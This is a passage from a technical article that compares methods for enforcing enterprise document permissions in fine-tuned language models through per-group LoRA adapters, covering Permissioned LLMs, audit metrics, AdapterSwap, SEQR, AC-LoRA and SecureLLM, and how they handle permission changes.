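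Bhatt and colleagues don't report what share of documents or users their method covers in real companies, and they report no tests of the resulting models. In Microsoft's announcement of Frontier Tuning, Nathalie D'Hers, the company's corporate vice president for employee experience, says that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87% in a project with its personnel department. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks, and Frontier Tuning also changes the tools and instructions around the model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from training on restricted documents.

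A company could instead train all three models in the table. Alice would then have a model trained on all four documents, Charlie one trained on three, and Bob one trained on only the handbook. But the company would train on D1 three times and on D2 and D3 twice, and to remove D1 it would have to retrain all three models. A larger company with ten permission groups could need up to 1,023 models, one for each combination of groups that some employee has. Training a separate adapter for each permission group on one shared base model avoids most of this repetition.

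## One adapter for each permission group: Permissioned LLMs

The example company trains one adapter for each permission group: a handbook adapter on D1, a pay adapter on D2 and D3, and a closure adapter on D4. Jayaraman and colleagues, who presented this design at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, call it a Permissioned LLM (large language model). They prove that such a system answers each user only with weights trained on documents that user may read. They also propose two metrics for auditing a running system, but these provide much weaker evidence than the proof.

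### The software that chooses the adapters

Ordinary software around the model, which Jayaraman and colleagues call the "enclosing system", handles all permission decisions. It looks up a user's groups and loads the matching adapters. During training, it sends each batch of documents to the adapter for its group and switches the other adapters off.

In the IBM tutorial *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters*, Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues build a small version of such a system. Two support engineers share one Llama model. The first may use adapters trained on manuals for IBM's mainframes and servers, and the second may use an adapter trained on a storage manual. Every request carries a signed token that identifies the sender, and a gateway program rejects requests without a valid token before they reach the model. A policy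 program then checks which adapters the sender's role allows. If the second engineer asks about mainframes, the base model answers from general knowledge. The reply always names the base model, so an administrator has to check the server's logs to find out which adapter ran.

Separate adapters keep restricted material from unauthorised users only while the gateway works and the policies are right. If a bug gave Bob the pay adapter, nothing in the adapter itself would stop him from using it. *Secure LLM inference*, a companion article by the same IBM team, therefore goes too far when it promises that unauthorised users cannot reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances".

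### What the proof establishes

Let S be the set of permission groups that a user may read. For each group *s*, let W(s) be the weights that training on that group's documents changes. The weights available to the user are then:

W(S) = the union of W(s) over all groups *s* in S

Jayaraman and colleagues call an answer "relevant" to S if the model computes it using only W(S) and weights that belong to no group, such as those of the base model. A relevant answer in this sense can still be wrong or off the subject, because the definition concerns only which weights the model used. A system enforces access control correctly if every answer to every user is relevant to that user's groups.

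The proof for separate adapters is short:

1. Each adapter has its own weights, and training leaves the base model unchanged.
2. The software sends a group's documents only to the adapters assigned to that group.
3. When a question arrives, the software looks up S and loads only the adapters assigned to S.
4. The answer therefore depends only on the base model and on weights trained on documents in S.

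Jayaraman and colleagues explicitly assume that the enclosing system always knows which groups' documents a user may read, and that nobody can tamper with that information. Their proof also depends on correct ACLs and on a base model that contains no restricted documents. The all-documents rule behind Copilot Tuning depends on both conditions too.

Read literally, the definition has a gap. Suppose the company trains one adapter for Bob on D1, one for Charlie on D1 to D3, and one for Alice on all four documents. The handbook has changed the weights of all three adapters, so all three belong to W(handbook). Bob may read the handbook, so an answer computed with Alice's adapter would count as relevant to him, even though D4 helped to shape it. The proof avoids this by adding a condition to one of its lemmas that no group outside S has affected the adapter the user gets. This condition protects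 D4 and amounts to applying the all-documents rule to adapters.

### Activate, Merge and Union

Bob needs only the handbook adapter, while Charlie should benefit from two adapters and Alice from three. Jayaraman and colleagues try three ways to arrange this.

Activate switches on all the adapters a user may use and averages their effects. For Charlie, an adapted matrix in the model acts as:

W = W₀ + ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

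Here B₁A₁ is the handbook adapter and B₂A₂ is the pay adapter. Each works at half strength and also changes how the model processes questions meant for the other. Jayaraman and colleagues designed Activate mainly for users who belong to only one group. They report that performance collapsed when they averaged more than two adapters.

Merge also starts with one adapter per group. After training, the software combines the adapters for each set of groups that some user has and stores the result as a new adapter. This needs no further training on the documents. Jayaraman and colleagues tried several merging methods and chose one based on singular value decomposition, which rewrites the adapters in a common set of directions before combining them. With more than two groups, Merge worked better than Activate, but its performance still fell with each adapter added.

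Union trains a new adapter from scratch for each combination of groups. Alice's adapter learns from all four documents together, so no adapters have to be combined afterwards. Union gave the best results but needs the most training.

| Method | Adapters trained | Documents processed per pass | What Alice's question uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | 3 | 4 | Three adapters, averaged |
| Merge | 3, then 2 merged from them | 4 | One merged adapter |
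| Union | 3 | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | One adapter trained on D1 to D4 |

Three groups can form seven combinations, but Union needs only three adapters here because the employees have only three different sets of permissions. If a company with ten groups needed all 1,023 combinations, each group's documents would go into 512 adapters. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, had already rejected fine-tuning a model for every access policy because the number of models can double with each new group. Adapters are smaller than full models, but the company would need just as many of them. In the IBM tutorial an adapter takes up 10 to 50 megabytes, so 1,023 of them would fit in about 50 gigabytes. Training them would be a bigger problem than storing them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far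 fewer combinations than the maximum, which seems likely, but they have no company data to support this.

The methods also differ when permissions change. If Charlie loses access to the whole pay group, Activate can stop using the pay adapter at his next question. Union has to switch him to an adapter for his remaining groups, which in this case is the existing handbook adapter. But if Bob gained access to D4 and not to the pay group, Union would have to train a new adapter on D1 and D4. If Charlie lost D2 but kept D3, the company would have to split the pay group and train again under any of the methods, because the pay adapter was trained on both documents.

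### Why merged adapters interfere

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested whether merging gives poor results because two adapters change the same weights in conflicting directions. They split each adapter's change into a direction and a size, then averaged the directions separately from the sizes. On two-group combinations of short factual questions, Llama's accuracy was 0.53%, the same as with ordinary averaging. They conclude that the interference probably arises later, when the adapters' effects pass through the model's non-linear layers.

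With accuracy that low, however, the two methods could not differ by much. In another test on the same kind of questions, single adapters raised accuracy from 0.7% to 12.4%. If the two tests are comparable, merging removed almost all the benefit of training. They may not be comparable, because elsewhere in the paper the average gain from a single adapter is only about 1 percentage point. This particular repair didn't help, but the experiment is weak evidence about the cause.

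### Two ways to measure separation

The proof applies to the design, and a programmer can still make a mistake in building it. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore want an auditor to be able to test the finished system by asking it questions. Their general measure is access advantage. Let r(q, S) be a score between 0 and 1 for how well the system handles question *q* with the adapters for S. The system has an access advantage of at least α if:

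average of [r(q, S) ⊖ r(q, T)] ≥ α

The average is over questions about the documents in S, and T is a set of groups that doesn't overlap with S. The symbol ⊖ is whichever kind of difference suits the score, such as subtraction. For example, the auditor logs in as someone who may read only the pay group and asks a question about pay, then asks the same question as someone who may read only the handbook. If the scores are 0.70 and 0.15, the advantage for that question is 0.55. The system passes if the average advantage is large enough.

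The requirement that S and T don't overlap is hard to meet. Alice, Bob and Charlie can all read the handbook, so the auditor can't compare any two of them and has to invent accounts with unusual permissions. Under Union, even invented accounts don't work, because the handbook went into all three adapters. The auditor can instead ask only about documents that one user may read and the other may not. Jayaraman and colleagues do something similar for two of their datasets, where any two pairs of groups overlap because there are only three groups.

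The Utility Gap Index (UGI) is access advantage measured by the quality of answers. For two groups *i* and *j*, the gap on questions about *i* is:

gap(i, j) = |U(adapter i) − U(adapter j)|

U can be the share of answers that exactly match the correct answer, or a score for how similar the answers are to it in wording or meaning. The UGI is the average gap over all ordered pairs. Suppose the pay adapter gets 70% of pay questions right and the handbook adapter gets 15%, a gap of 0.55. On handbook questions, the handbook adapter gets 80% right and the pay adapter gets 35%, a gap of 0.45. The UGI for these two groups is (0.55 + 0.45)/2 = 0.50.

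The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference. The auditor switches on the adapter trained on the pay documents and tests whether the model's token probabilities distinguish those documents from the handbook documents. The simplest test uses the loss, which should be lower for texts the adapter was trained on. Suppose two passages about pay have losses of 1.1 and 1.6, and two handbook passages have losses of 1.4 and 2.3. The pay passage has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs of a pay passage and a handbook passage, so the area under the curve is 3/4 = 0.75. If the same test with the handbook adapter gives 1.00, the DDI is the average, (0.75 + 1.00)/2 = 0.875.

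Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high DDI as good, on the grounds that each adapter should respond to its own group's documents and not to another group's. Most research on membership inference treats a high score as bad, because it means that a model reveals its training data.

### The experiments

Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five public datasets. None had real access lists, so they treated subjects as permission groups. They trained each adapter for five passes over the data and ran each setting only once. The table shows Llama's gap in exact-match accuracy when a user has access to two groups.

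| Dataset | Content | Groups | Training examples | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | 3 | 2,936 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 3 | 360 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 4,089 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | Reuters news articles | 4 | 45,622 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
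| PubMedQA | Medical articles with questions | 10 | 200,000 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Union had the largest gap on every dataset with an accuracy score, and on SimpleQA its gap was about three times that of the other methods. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to interference. When a combined adapter answers its own groups' questions badly, its lead over an adapter for other groups shrinks. Activate and Merge are therefore less useful, but their lower UGI doesn't mean they let more restricted content through.

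Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a UGI above 0.2 for exact-match accuracy is enough to conclude that access control works. Activate doesn't meet that threshold on RCV1, where its UGI is 0.03, although it uses only permitted adapters. Their shared adapter with labels alone, which doesn't separate weights at all, had a UGI close to zero on every dataset. An auditor who saw only the UGI could hardly distinguish the two systems on RCV1.

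The DDI does distinguish them. On RCV1, the loss test gives 0.96 for Activate and 0.90 for Merge with two groups, compared with 0.50 for labels with a single group. On SimpleQA, the three methods score between 0.95 and 0.97 on the same test, even though their accuracy gaps range from 0.18 to 0.59.

The metrics differ most on PubMedQA, which Jayaraman and colleagues divided into ten groups by clustering articles with similar meanings. On the wording and meaning scores, the utility gap was at most 0.01 for two groups, so the choice of active adapters made almost no difference to the answers. With one group active, Llama's DDI was still between 0.77 and 1.00, depending on the membership test. The 1.00 came from a test that subtracts the base model's loss from the fine-tuned model's, which isolates the effect of fine-tuning. These tests use the probability of every token, so they can identify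 a training text from a shift in probability too small to change any answer. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that DDI is the better metric for auditing.

The accuracy gap on SimpleQA, about 0.50 when a user had one group, can only come from questions that the adapters saw in training. Llama's separate adapters answered 55% of those questions correctly, but only 2% of the questions held out from training. Testing on training questions is reasonable for an audit, since restricted documents are training documents, but it doesn't show that an adapter helps with new questions. Separation seems to have made the model worse at new questions on SimpleQA, where a single adapter trained on all ten groups got 52% of the training questions and 17% of the held-out questions right. Each separate adapter had only about 400 examples to learn from. On RCV1, with thousands of examples per group, separate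 adapters scored 18% on held-out questions and the shared adapter 17%.

### What a high DDI can and cannot show

A test that compares pay documents with handbook documents could produce a DDI of 0.98 from differences in vocabulary alone, whatever the model had learned. *SoK* (2024) demonstrates this problem in other research on membership inference. A classifier based only on which words a text contained, with no access to the language model, separated supposed training texts from outside texts significantly better than chance.

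The results with labels suggest that the same thing happens here. On SimpleQA, the label-based Llama model averaged 0.50 on one membership test, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so most pairs of groups must have scored close to one extreme or the other. The test was separating the texts very well, even though the labels had no effect on the model. The average was still 0.50 because the DDI tests each pair in both directions. If a model behaves the same whichever group is active, a score of 0.95 for art against sport comes with a score of 0.05 for sport against art.

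Because of this cancelling, differences in vocabulary alone can't raise the average above 0.5, so the high averages for separate adapters show that switching adapters changes the model's behaviour. They don't show whether an adapter has memorised particular documents or only learned their subject, since an adapter trained on chemistry questions would make other chemistry questions more probable too. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to compare the training documents with unseen documents from the same group, which is much harder. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which carefully matches training texts with outside texts, the best membership test reaches only 0.68. That benchmark covers a model's pretraining and later training stages, so the figure might well be higher for an adapter trained five times on a few hundred examples.

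Even if the DDI measured memory of documents perfectly, it would not measure what Bob can learn. Tiwari and colleagues define the property that a company actually wants, which they call non-interference. Let M(D, S, q) be the probabilities of all possible answers to question *q*, from a system trained on documents D, for a user who may read the groups in S. Non-interference requires that for any two collections D and D′ that contain the same documents in S:

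M(D, S, q) = M(D′, S, q) for every question q

Suppose the company replaced D4 with a plan to open an office instead of closing one, and retrained everything. Under non-interference, every possible answer to Bob would have exactly the same probability as before, so he could learn nothing about D4, whatever he asked.

DDI can be high even when this property fails seriously. Suppose the closure group has 100 documents and someone accidentally puts one of them in the handbook adapter's training data. Before the mistake, the test with the handbook adapter separated the two groups perfectly and scored 1.00. Now 99 closure documents still look untrained, but the misplaced one looks like a handbook document, so comparisons with it come out right about half the time. The score falls only to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. An auditor would consider that an excellent score, even though the misplaced document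 could be the one that gives the closing date.

The UGI can miss problems too. In the example calculation, the handbook adapter answered 15% of pay questions correctly. Those answers might be lucky guesses from general knowledge or come from leaked salary data, and the gap is 0.55 either way. To tell these apart, the auditor should compare Bob's system with a model that has never seen the pay documents. The UGI also discards the sign of the difference. If a programmer accidentally swapped the handbook and pay adapters, Bob would get 70% of pay questions right and a payroll user 15%. The gap would still be 0.55, and the audit would pass. The DDI would expose this mistake, because the test would favour the wrong group's documents and score below 0.5.

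A low DDI doesn't mean that anything has leaked. A company that trained no adapters would score 0.5 and leak nothing, since the base model contains none of its documents. Two groups with nearly identical documents would also score close to 0.5, however strictly the software kept their adapters apart.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues interpret the metric in the opposite way to its inventors. Their adapters had an average DDI of 0.65, and they took this above-chance score as proof that combining adapters "does not guarantee privacy". Jayaraman and colleagues would consider the same score disappointingly weak separation. Neither interpretation shows what Bob can learn, because the test measures how strongly the model recognises a group's documents when that group's own adapter is switched on, and the people who use that adapter are allowed to read those documents.

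### What the guarantee rests on

Jayaraman and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They say that the guarantee comes from the construction, because the model never uses weights trained on forbidden documents, and that the metrics check whether programmers implemented the construction correctly. They also acknowledge that DDI is only as good as the best available membership test. If their assumptions hold and each adapter's training is independent of the others, Activate satisfies non-interference regardless of its DDI score.

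But the reply also limits what they can claim from their results. They write that high DDI values confirm that "access control remains uncompromised" when the utility gap is small. The values show only that the adapters differ and that the software uses the user's groups. This is worth checking because the label-based system failed this test, but an audit also needs to catch a single misplaced document or one wrong entry in a permission table.

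A company can check permissions more directly by recording which documents went into each adapter and which adapters the software loaded, since the proof depends on both. The IBM system already logs the adapter used for each request. An auditor can compare these records with the current ACLs without running a membership test. The company could also plant an invented fact in each group's documents, such as a code name that appears nowhere else, then log in as Bob and try hard to extract the facts he shouldn't know.

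The company could even test non-interference itself by replacing D4 with unrelated text, training again with the same random numbers, and comparing the two handbook adapters. If nothing from D4 affects the handbook adapter, the two files should be identical. They might still differ harmlessly, because some hardware adds numbers in a slightly different order each time. A shared training run could also cause a difference, since the amount of text in D4 might change the order of the handbook batches or the size of the training steps. Training each adapter in a separate run removes that influence.

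The design would be hard to scale even with better audits. Jayaraman and colleagues say that it does not support deep hierarchies of overlapping groups and has trouble beyond a handful of groups. A large company might have 500 distinct ACLs, and therefore 500 permission groups, and one manager might be allowed to read 60 of them. Activate would have to average 60 adapters, when it already has trouble with three. Union would train one adapter on all 60 groups, then another for any manager with a slightly different list. Most of a manager's questions probably concern only one or two of those groups, so a practical system has to work out which ones without using anything from groups the manager isn't allowed to read.

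## Choosing and combining adapters for each question: AdapterSwap, AC-LoRA and SecureLLM

A manager who may read documents from 60 permission groups usually asks about only one or two groups at a time. Loading only the adapters relevant to the question avoids most of the interference that degrades an average of all 60 adapters. The company also doesn't have to train an adapter for every combination of groups. Systems that work this way exclude the adapters the user isn't allowed to use, rank the rest by relevance to the question, and combine the outputs of the best few.

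To decide which adapters to discard, the software can apply the all-documents rule to each adapter separately. If T(i) is the set of documents used to train adapter *i*, and R(u) is the set that user *u* may read, the permitted adapters are:

P(u) = { i : T(i) ⊆ R(u) }

Bob's set contains only the handbook adapter, Charlie's contains the handbook and pay adapters, and Alice's contains all three. After this step, the main question is how useful the answers are, provided the ranking doesn't use restricted documents.

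### Picking one adapter: AdapterSwap

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, describe a system that prepares its adapters in advance and chooses among them when a question arrives.

1. The company sorts its documents by who may read them, and splits large groups further so that each part trains quickly.
2. It trains one LoRA adapter on each part.
3. A separate model turns sample texts from each part into vectors of 768 numbers. A method called linear discriminant analysis then shortens the vectors, keeping the directions that best separate one part's texts from another's.
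4. The software fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each part's shortened vectors, with centre μᵢ and spread Σᵢ.
5. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector *z* in the same way and picks the permitted adapter whose distribution is densest at that point:

i* = the *i* in P(u) with the largest N(z; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Suppose Charlie asks how the next pay round will affect the Leeds office. The density might be 0.6 for the closure adapter, 0.3 for the pay adapter and 0.1 for the handbook adapter. Charlie isn't allowed to use the closure adapter, so the software loads the pay adapter, which has the next highest density. If Alice asked the same question, the software would load the closure adapter, because she is allowed to use it.

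Fleshman and colleagues tested the system on just over a million web pages from 21 sites, including Medium, Booking.com and *Wired*, and treated each site as a permission group. They gave each model the first half of a page from the training data and measured how well it predicted the second half. They measured this by perplexity, which is e^L for an average loss of L. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

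| Base model | Correct adapter | Top-ranked adapter | Top two combined | Top three combined | Correct adapter forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 28.2 |

The top-ranked adapter was the correct one for 69% to 81% of pages, depending on the model. With a simpler way of shortening the vectors, which ignores the group labels, the range was 45% to 53%.

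The correct adapter was among the top two for at least 82% of pages, yet for three of the four models, combining those two gave worse results than using a wrong adapter alone. In *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) trace such failures to an interaction between the adapters' weights and the data they process. Once added to the model, an adapter trained only on travel pages also changes how the model processes scientific articles.

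The last column shows the results when the user isn't allowed to use the correct adapter. Fleshman and colleagues take the higher perplexity as evidence that access control works. But the software loaded the next-best adapter instead, so part of the rise may come from using an unsuitable adapter. Comparing the results with those of a model never trained on the forbidden site would be a better test of leakage.

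### Keeping restricted documents out of the ranking

AdapterSwap's ranking does use restricted documents. To find the directions that best separate the groups, the software compares sample texts from every group, including the closure group. If the company replaced D4 with a different plan, those directions could shift, and a question from Charlie might go to the handbook adapter instead of the pay adapter. Charlie would learn almost nothing from this, but the system does not have strict non-interference, because a document he is not allowed to read can affect his answer.

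Two of AdapterSwap's developers later set a stricter standard in *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025). They rule out training the adapter selector on data from several restricted groups, because an attacker might extract information from the selector. AdapterSwap seems to fail this standard because it learns its ranking from labelled samples of every group.

SEQR ranks adapters by their own response to the question. An adapter adds BAx to a layer's output for an input vector *x*, and this addition tends to be larger when the input resembles the adapter's training data. Some adapters respond strongly to everything, so the software corrects for each one's usual response:

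sᵢ = (‖BᵢAx‖ − mᵢ) / dᵢ

Here mᵢ and dᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the response on adapter *i*'s own training data. All adapters share one matrix A, which is random and never trained. Each score therefore depends only on the base model, A and one group's documents, so the software can rank Charlie's two adapters without using anything from the closure group.

Sharing A also makes the ranking fast. The software rewrites each Bᵢ as QᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is a small square matrix and multiplying by Qᵢ doesn't change a vector's length. It can then compute ‖RᵢAx‖, which equals ‖BᵢAx‖. For 1,000 adapters of rank 8 in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, this takes about 64,000 operations per input vector, compared with 66 million for computing every response in full.

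Fleshman and Van Durme tested SEQR with ten adapters on ten standard language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On average, the adapters SEQR chose reached 93.5% of the correct adapter's accuracy, while averaging all ten adapters reached 67.5%.

The direction of an adapter's response may be a better basis for choosing adapters than its size. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) stores each adapter's average response to its own training examples, then chooses the adapters whose response to the question is closest in direction to their stored average. With 48 adapters for Llama-2-7B, this method averaged 50.2 across a range of language tasks. Fleshman and Van Durme's earlier method, which uses the size of the response, scored 48.2, and using the correct adapter scored 58.2. With the larger Llama-2-13B, *LoRAWeaver* scored 56.9, the earlier method 46.7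 and the correct adapter 62.7.

D Souza and colleagues also ran a test that withheld each task's own adapter, much as a system would for a user without permission to use it. The smaller model's score fell only from 50.2 to 47.7. Another adapter can often supply a similar skill, since one trained on French translation may help with German, but only D2's adapter can supply a salary figure that appears only in D2. Benchmarks built from language tasks can therefore measure how well a system picks a skill, but they are poor tests of whether it protects restricted facts or makes them available to the right people.

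### Weighting several adapters: AC-LoRA

Lazier, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, combine several adapters according to how closely their training documents match the question. The system, which Huawei developed, keeps a vector for each document alongside the adapters. PaperNotes' *AC-LoRA*, an unofficial summary, describes the steps:

1. Exclude the vectors of all documents whose adapters the user may not use.
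2. Find the *k* remaining documents most similar to the question. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
3. For each adapter, average the similarities of its documents found in the search. Call this average sᵢ, and drop any adapter whose average falls below a threshold.
4. Turn the averages into weights that add up to 1.
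5. Add the adapters' outputs to the base model's output in those proportions.

The last two steps are:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ), summed over the adapters *j* that remain

output = W₀x + Σ wᵢBᵢAᵢx

Suppose Alice asks what closing the office would cost in redundancy pay. The averages are 0.8 for the closure adapter, 0.7 for the pay adapter and 0.2 for the handbook adapter. With a threshold of 0.5, the handbook adapter is excluded, and the other two get weights of 0.52 and 0.48. A plain average of all the adapters she may use would have given each of the three a weight of one third.

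Weights calculated this way are never far apart. Even averages of 0.9 and 0.5 give weights of 0.60 and 0.40, so the search and the threshold mostly determine which adapters are used. D Souza and colleagues use a similar formula but first multiply the scores by a constant. With a constant of 10, Alice's weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

Lazier and colleagues evaluated AC-LoRA on two text datasets and report that it matches or exceeds the best existing methods of mixing adapters and needs no training to choose adapters. FlanV2 is a collection of language tasks, and RepLiQA contains questions about invented documents. RepLiQA is the more relevant test for permissions because the base model can't have already learned the answers.

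The code for Huawei's *AC-LoRA* paper ran on two graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. It can keep all the adapters in memory or load them only when a question needs them, which saves memory but makes answers slower.

By the end of the second step, AC-LoRA has found the permitted documents that match the question. A filtered retrieval system would now put their text in the prompt, but AC-LoRA loads the adapters trained on them. An adapter is therefore worth training only if it contributes something the text wouldn't, such as a pattern spread across the whole group of documents.

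One feature of AC-LoRA could reveal restricted information directly. If the most relevant adapter is one the user may not use, the system adds a hint that the best information may be inaccessible. This helps when Charlie needs to know whom to ask for permission. But Bob could ask about closing the Leeds office, then York, then Bristol. If only the Leeds question produces the hint, he has good reason to suspect a restricted document about Leeds exists. The software has to search documents Bob may not read to produce the hint, so D4 affects what he sees even if every adapter is completely separate. A company could avoid this by switching the hint off or limiting it to groups whose existence isn't secret.

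### Questions that need two restricted sources

In AdapterSwap's tests, each page belonged to one group, so combining adapters could not add anything the correct adapter lacked. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder test, in which the answer needs information from two or three groups but no adapter was trained on more than one.

Their model translates questions into SQL, the standard database query language. A correct query has to use the right table and column names, which Alabdulkareem and colleagues treat as secret because a database's layout can itself be sensitive. They generated three databases of two or three tables each and trained a separate Llama-2-7B adapter for each database on about 100,000 questions and queries. In one of the harder questions, the user asks for people who appear both as store managers in Texas and as teachers whose classes earned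 high grades, so the query needs columns from a shop database and a school database.

Existing ways of merging adapters do badly here. One, LoraHub, adds the adapters' matrices together before multiplying them. For two adapters, this gives:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The first two terms are the adapters themselves. The other two each combine half of one adapter with half of the other, and those halves were never trained together. Another method, PEM Addition, avoids these extra terms by adding only the finished outputs. But when the query needs a column from the school database, the shop adapter still contributes to the result, and it was trained to favour shop columns.

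At any point in a query, usually only one database is relevant, so Alabdulkareem and colleagues expect that database's adapter to respond strongly and the others weakly. Their first method, maximum difference, therefore compares the adapters' outputs number by number in each layer and keeps whichever value is furthest from zero.

Their second method, logit composition, works better. The software runs the whole model once with each permitted adapter. Each run gives every possible next token *t* a score, called a logit. The software keeps the highest score for each token:

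z(t) = max zᵢ(t), taken over all *i* in P(u)

Suppose the company's pay and closure records are databases, and Alice asks for salaries at offices that are about to close. The software is partway through writing the database query, and the next item should be the column "closing_date". The closure adapter scores "closing_date" at 9 and "salary" at 2, while the pay adapter scores "closing_date" at 1 and "salary" at 5. The software keeps the higher score for each column, which is 9 for "closing_date" and 5 for "salary", so it writes "closing_date". If the pay adapter had scored "salary" at 10, the software would have wrongly written "salary", because it picks the column with the highest score even when the adapter that gave the score is wrong.

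Alabdulkareem and colleagues scored the results by edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the model's conditions into the correct ones, divided by the size of the correct ones. A perfect score is zero. The table averages their scores over the databases and combinations of databases, with all three adapters in use.

| Method | One database | Two or three databases | Two or three, reworded by ChatGPT |
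|---|---|---|---|
| LoraHub | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.03 |
| PEM Addition | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Maximum difference | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Logit composition | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| One adapter trained on all three databases | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| One adapter also trained on combined questions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The last two rows are insecure comparisons, because a single adapter holds everything. On combined questions, logit composition came closer to the correct queries than the first of them, although its adapters were trained separately. That is a good result for separation, but Alabdulkareem and colleagues don't report how often logit composition's queries returned the right result. The insecure adapter trained on all three databases had an average distance of 0.60, and its queries returned the right result for less than 2% of combined questions. In the reworded test, the adapter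 trained on combined questions had a distance of 0.2 on two of the combinations and got only 21% and 29% of those questions right. A distance of about 0.3 could therefore mean that most queries fail. The researchers expect better results from a stronger base model than Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023.

The databases were also prepared to make combination easier. Every column had a distinctive name, and tables joined automatically wherever they shared a column, so the model only had to write the conditions. Without this preparation, logit composition's average distance over all the questions doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Neither adapter can learn from its own data how two databases connect.

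Ordinary documents can't be arranged so neatly. If Alice asks whether closing the office would break a promise made in the pay notes, the model must reason about D3 and D4 together, and taking each word from whichever adapter scores it highest may not be enough. Filtered retrieval would put both documents in one prompt. Alabdulkareem and colleagues argue that retrieval is insufficient because a system can't reliably search for information in a field it doesn't understand. But the layouts of three small databases would fit easily in a prompt, and they don't report a comparison with that approach.

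Logit composition is also slow, because it runs the full model once per adapter for every token. For the manager with 60 groups, each answer would take about 60 times as much computation. A ranking step could first cut the 60 adapters to two or three, but the answer would fail if that step dropped an adapter the question needed.

### When documents and permissions change

Suppose the company withdraws Charlie's access to D3, the notes on the next pay round, but still lets him read D2. The pay adapter was trained on both. Under the rule for permitted adapters, Charlie immediately loses the whole adapter, because he can no longer read every document it was trained on. To give him an adapter that covers D2, the company has to train a new one from the base model on D2 alone, because further training of the old adapter could leave traces of D3.

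Alice can keep using the old pay adapter because she may still read both documents. The handbook and closure adapters don't change either. D3 now has the same readers as D4, so an administrator could retrain the closure adapter on both, but the permissions don't require it. One new rule and one training run are enough. The drawback is that D2 is now in two adapters, so if the company ever deletes D2, it will have to replace both.

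Other changes follow the same logic:

| Change | New access rule | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie loses both D2 and D3 | Bar him from the pay adapter | None |
| Dana joins payroll | Let her use the handbook and pay adapters | None |
| Charlie loses only D3 | Bar him from the pay adapter | A new adapter on D2 |
| The company deletes D3 | Bar everyone from the pay adapter | A new adapter on D2 |
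| The company adds D5 for Alice and Charlie | Let both use its adapter | An adapter on D5, or a new pay adapter |
| The company opens D3 to Bob | Let Bob use the new adapter | An adapter on D3, or a new handbook adapter |

The company can wait until the weekend to train a new adapter when it gives someone more access, because the assistant will only be less useful until then. But when it takes access away, it has to change the rule immediately, even if the new adapter isn't ready.

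Fleshman and colleagues tested deletion by removing documents from an adapter's training data and retraining the adapter. Perplexity on the removed documents rose from 1.8 to 11.9 for Llama-2, and from 1.7 to 25.8 for Gemma. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less compute than retraining on everything. That figure must apply to the smallest parts of the data, since the average of the 21 parts holds a twenty-first of the documents and retraining its adapter would take about 21 times less compute.

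They also tested adding new documents, using a year of news articles divided by month. An adapter trained on each new month in turn quickly got worse at predicting articles from the first month. Retraining it on all the months together worked better, but performance on the first month still declined as the data grew. With a separate adapter for each month, the first month's adapter never changed, so its performance stayed constant.

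When the company deletes a document, it has to clean up more than the adapter. AC-LoRA's store holds a vector for D3, and the other systems keep averages or distributions calculated partly from D3. The company also has to delete any merged adapters that include the old pay adapter. llm-d's *adapter rollout*, a guide from an open-source project for running language models on many servers, describes how to introduce a new adapter version in phases. This is sensible for routine updates, but after a deletion the old version would still answer some questions during the rollout, so the company should block the old version first.

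A new rule can take effect as quickly with adapters as with filtered retrieval. In the IBM system that Venkatesh and colleagues describe, the gateway checks the user's permissions before it chooses the most similar adapter. It looks up the rules for the user and the model in memory each time a request arrives, according to the system's documentation, llm-d's *secure inference*. A system that reads the user's role from a login token might keep applying an old role until the token expires. If the software copies ACLs from SharePoint once a night, it will pick up D3 the next morning, as a search index would.

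Filtered retrieval can stop showing Charlie D3 without affecting D2, but with adapters he also loses what the model learned from D2 until training finishes. Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained each of their adapters in less than an hour on one graphics processor, but a large group could take much longer. In the meantime, the company could give Charlie passages from D2 through retrieval.

### How many adapters to train

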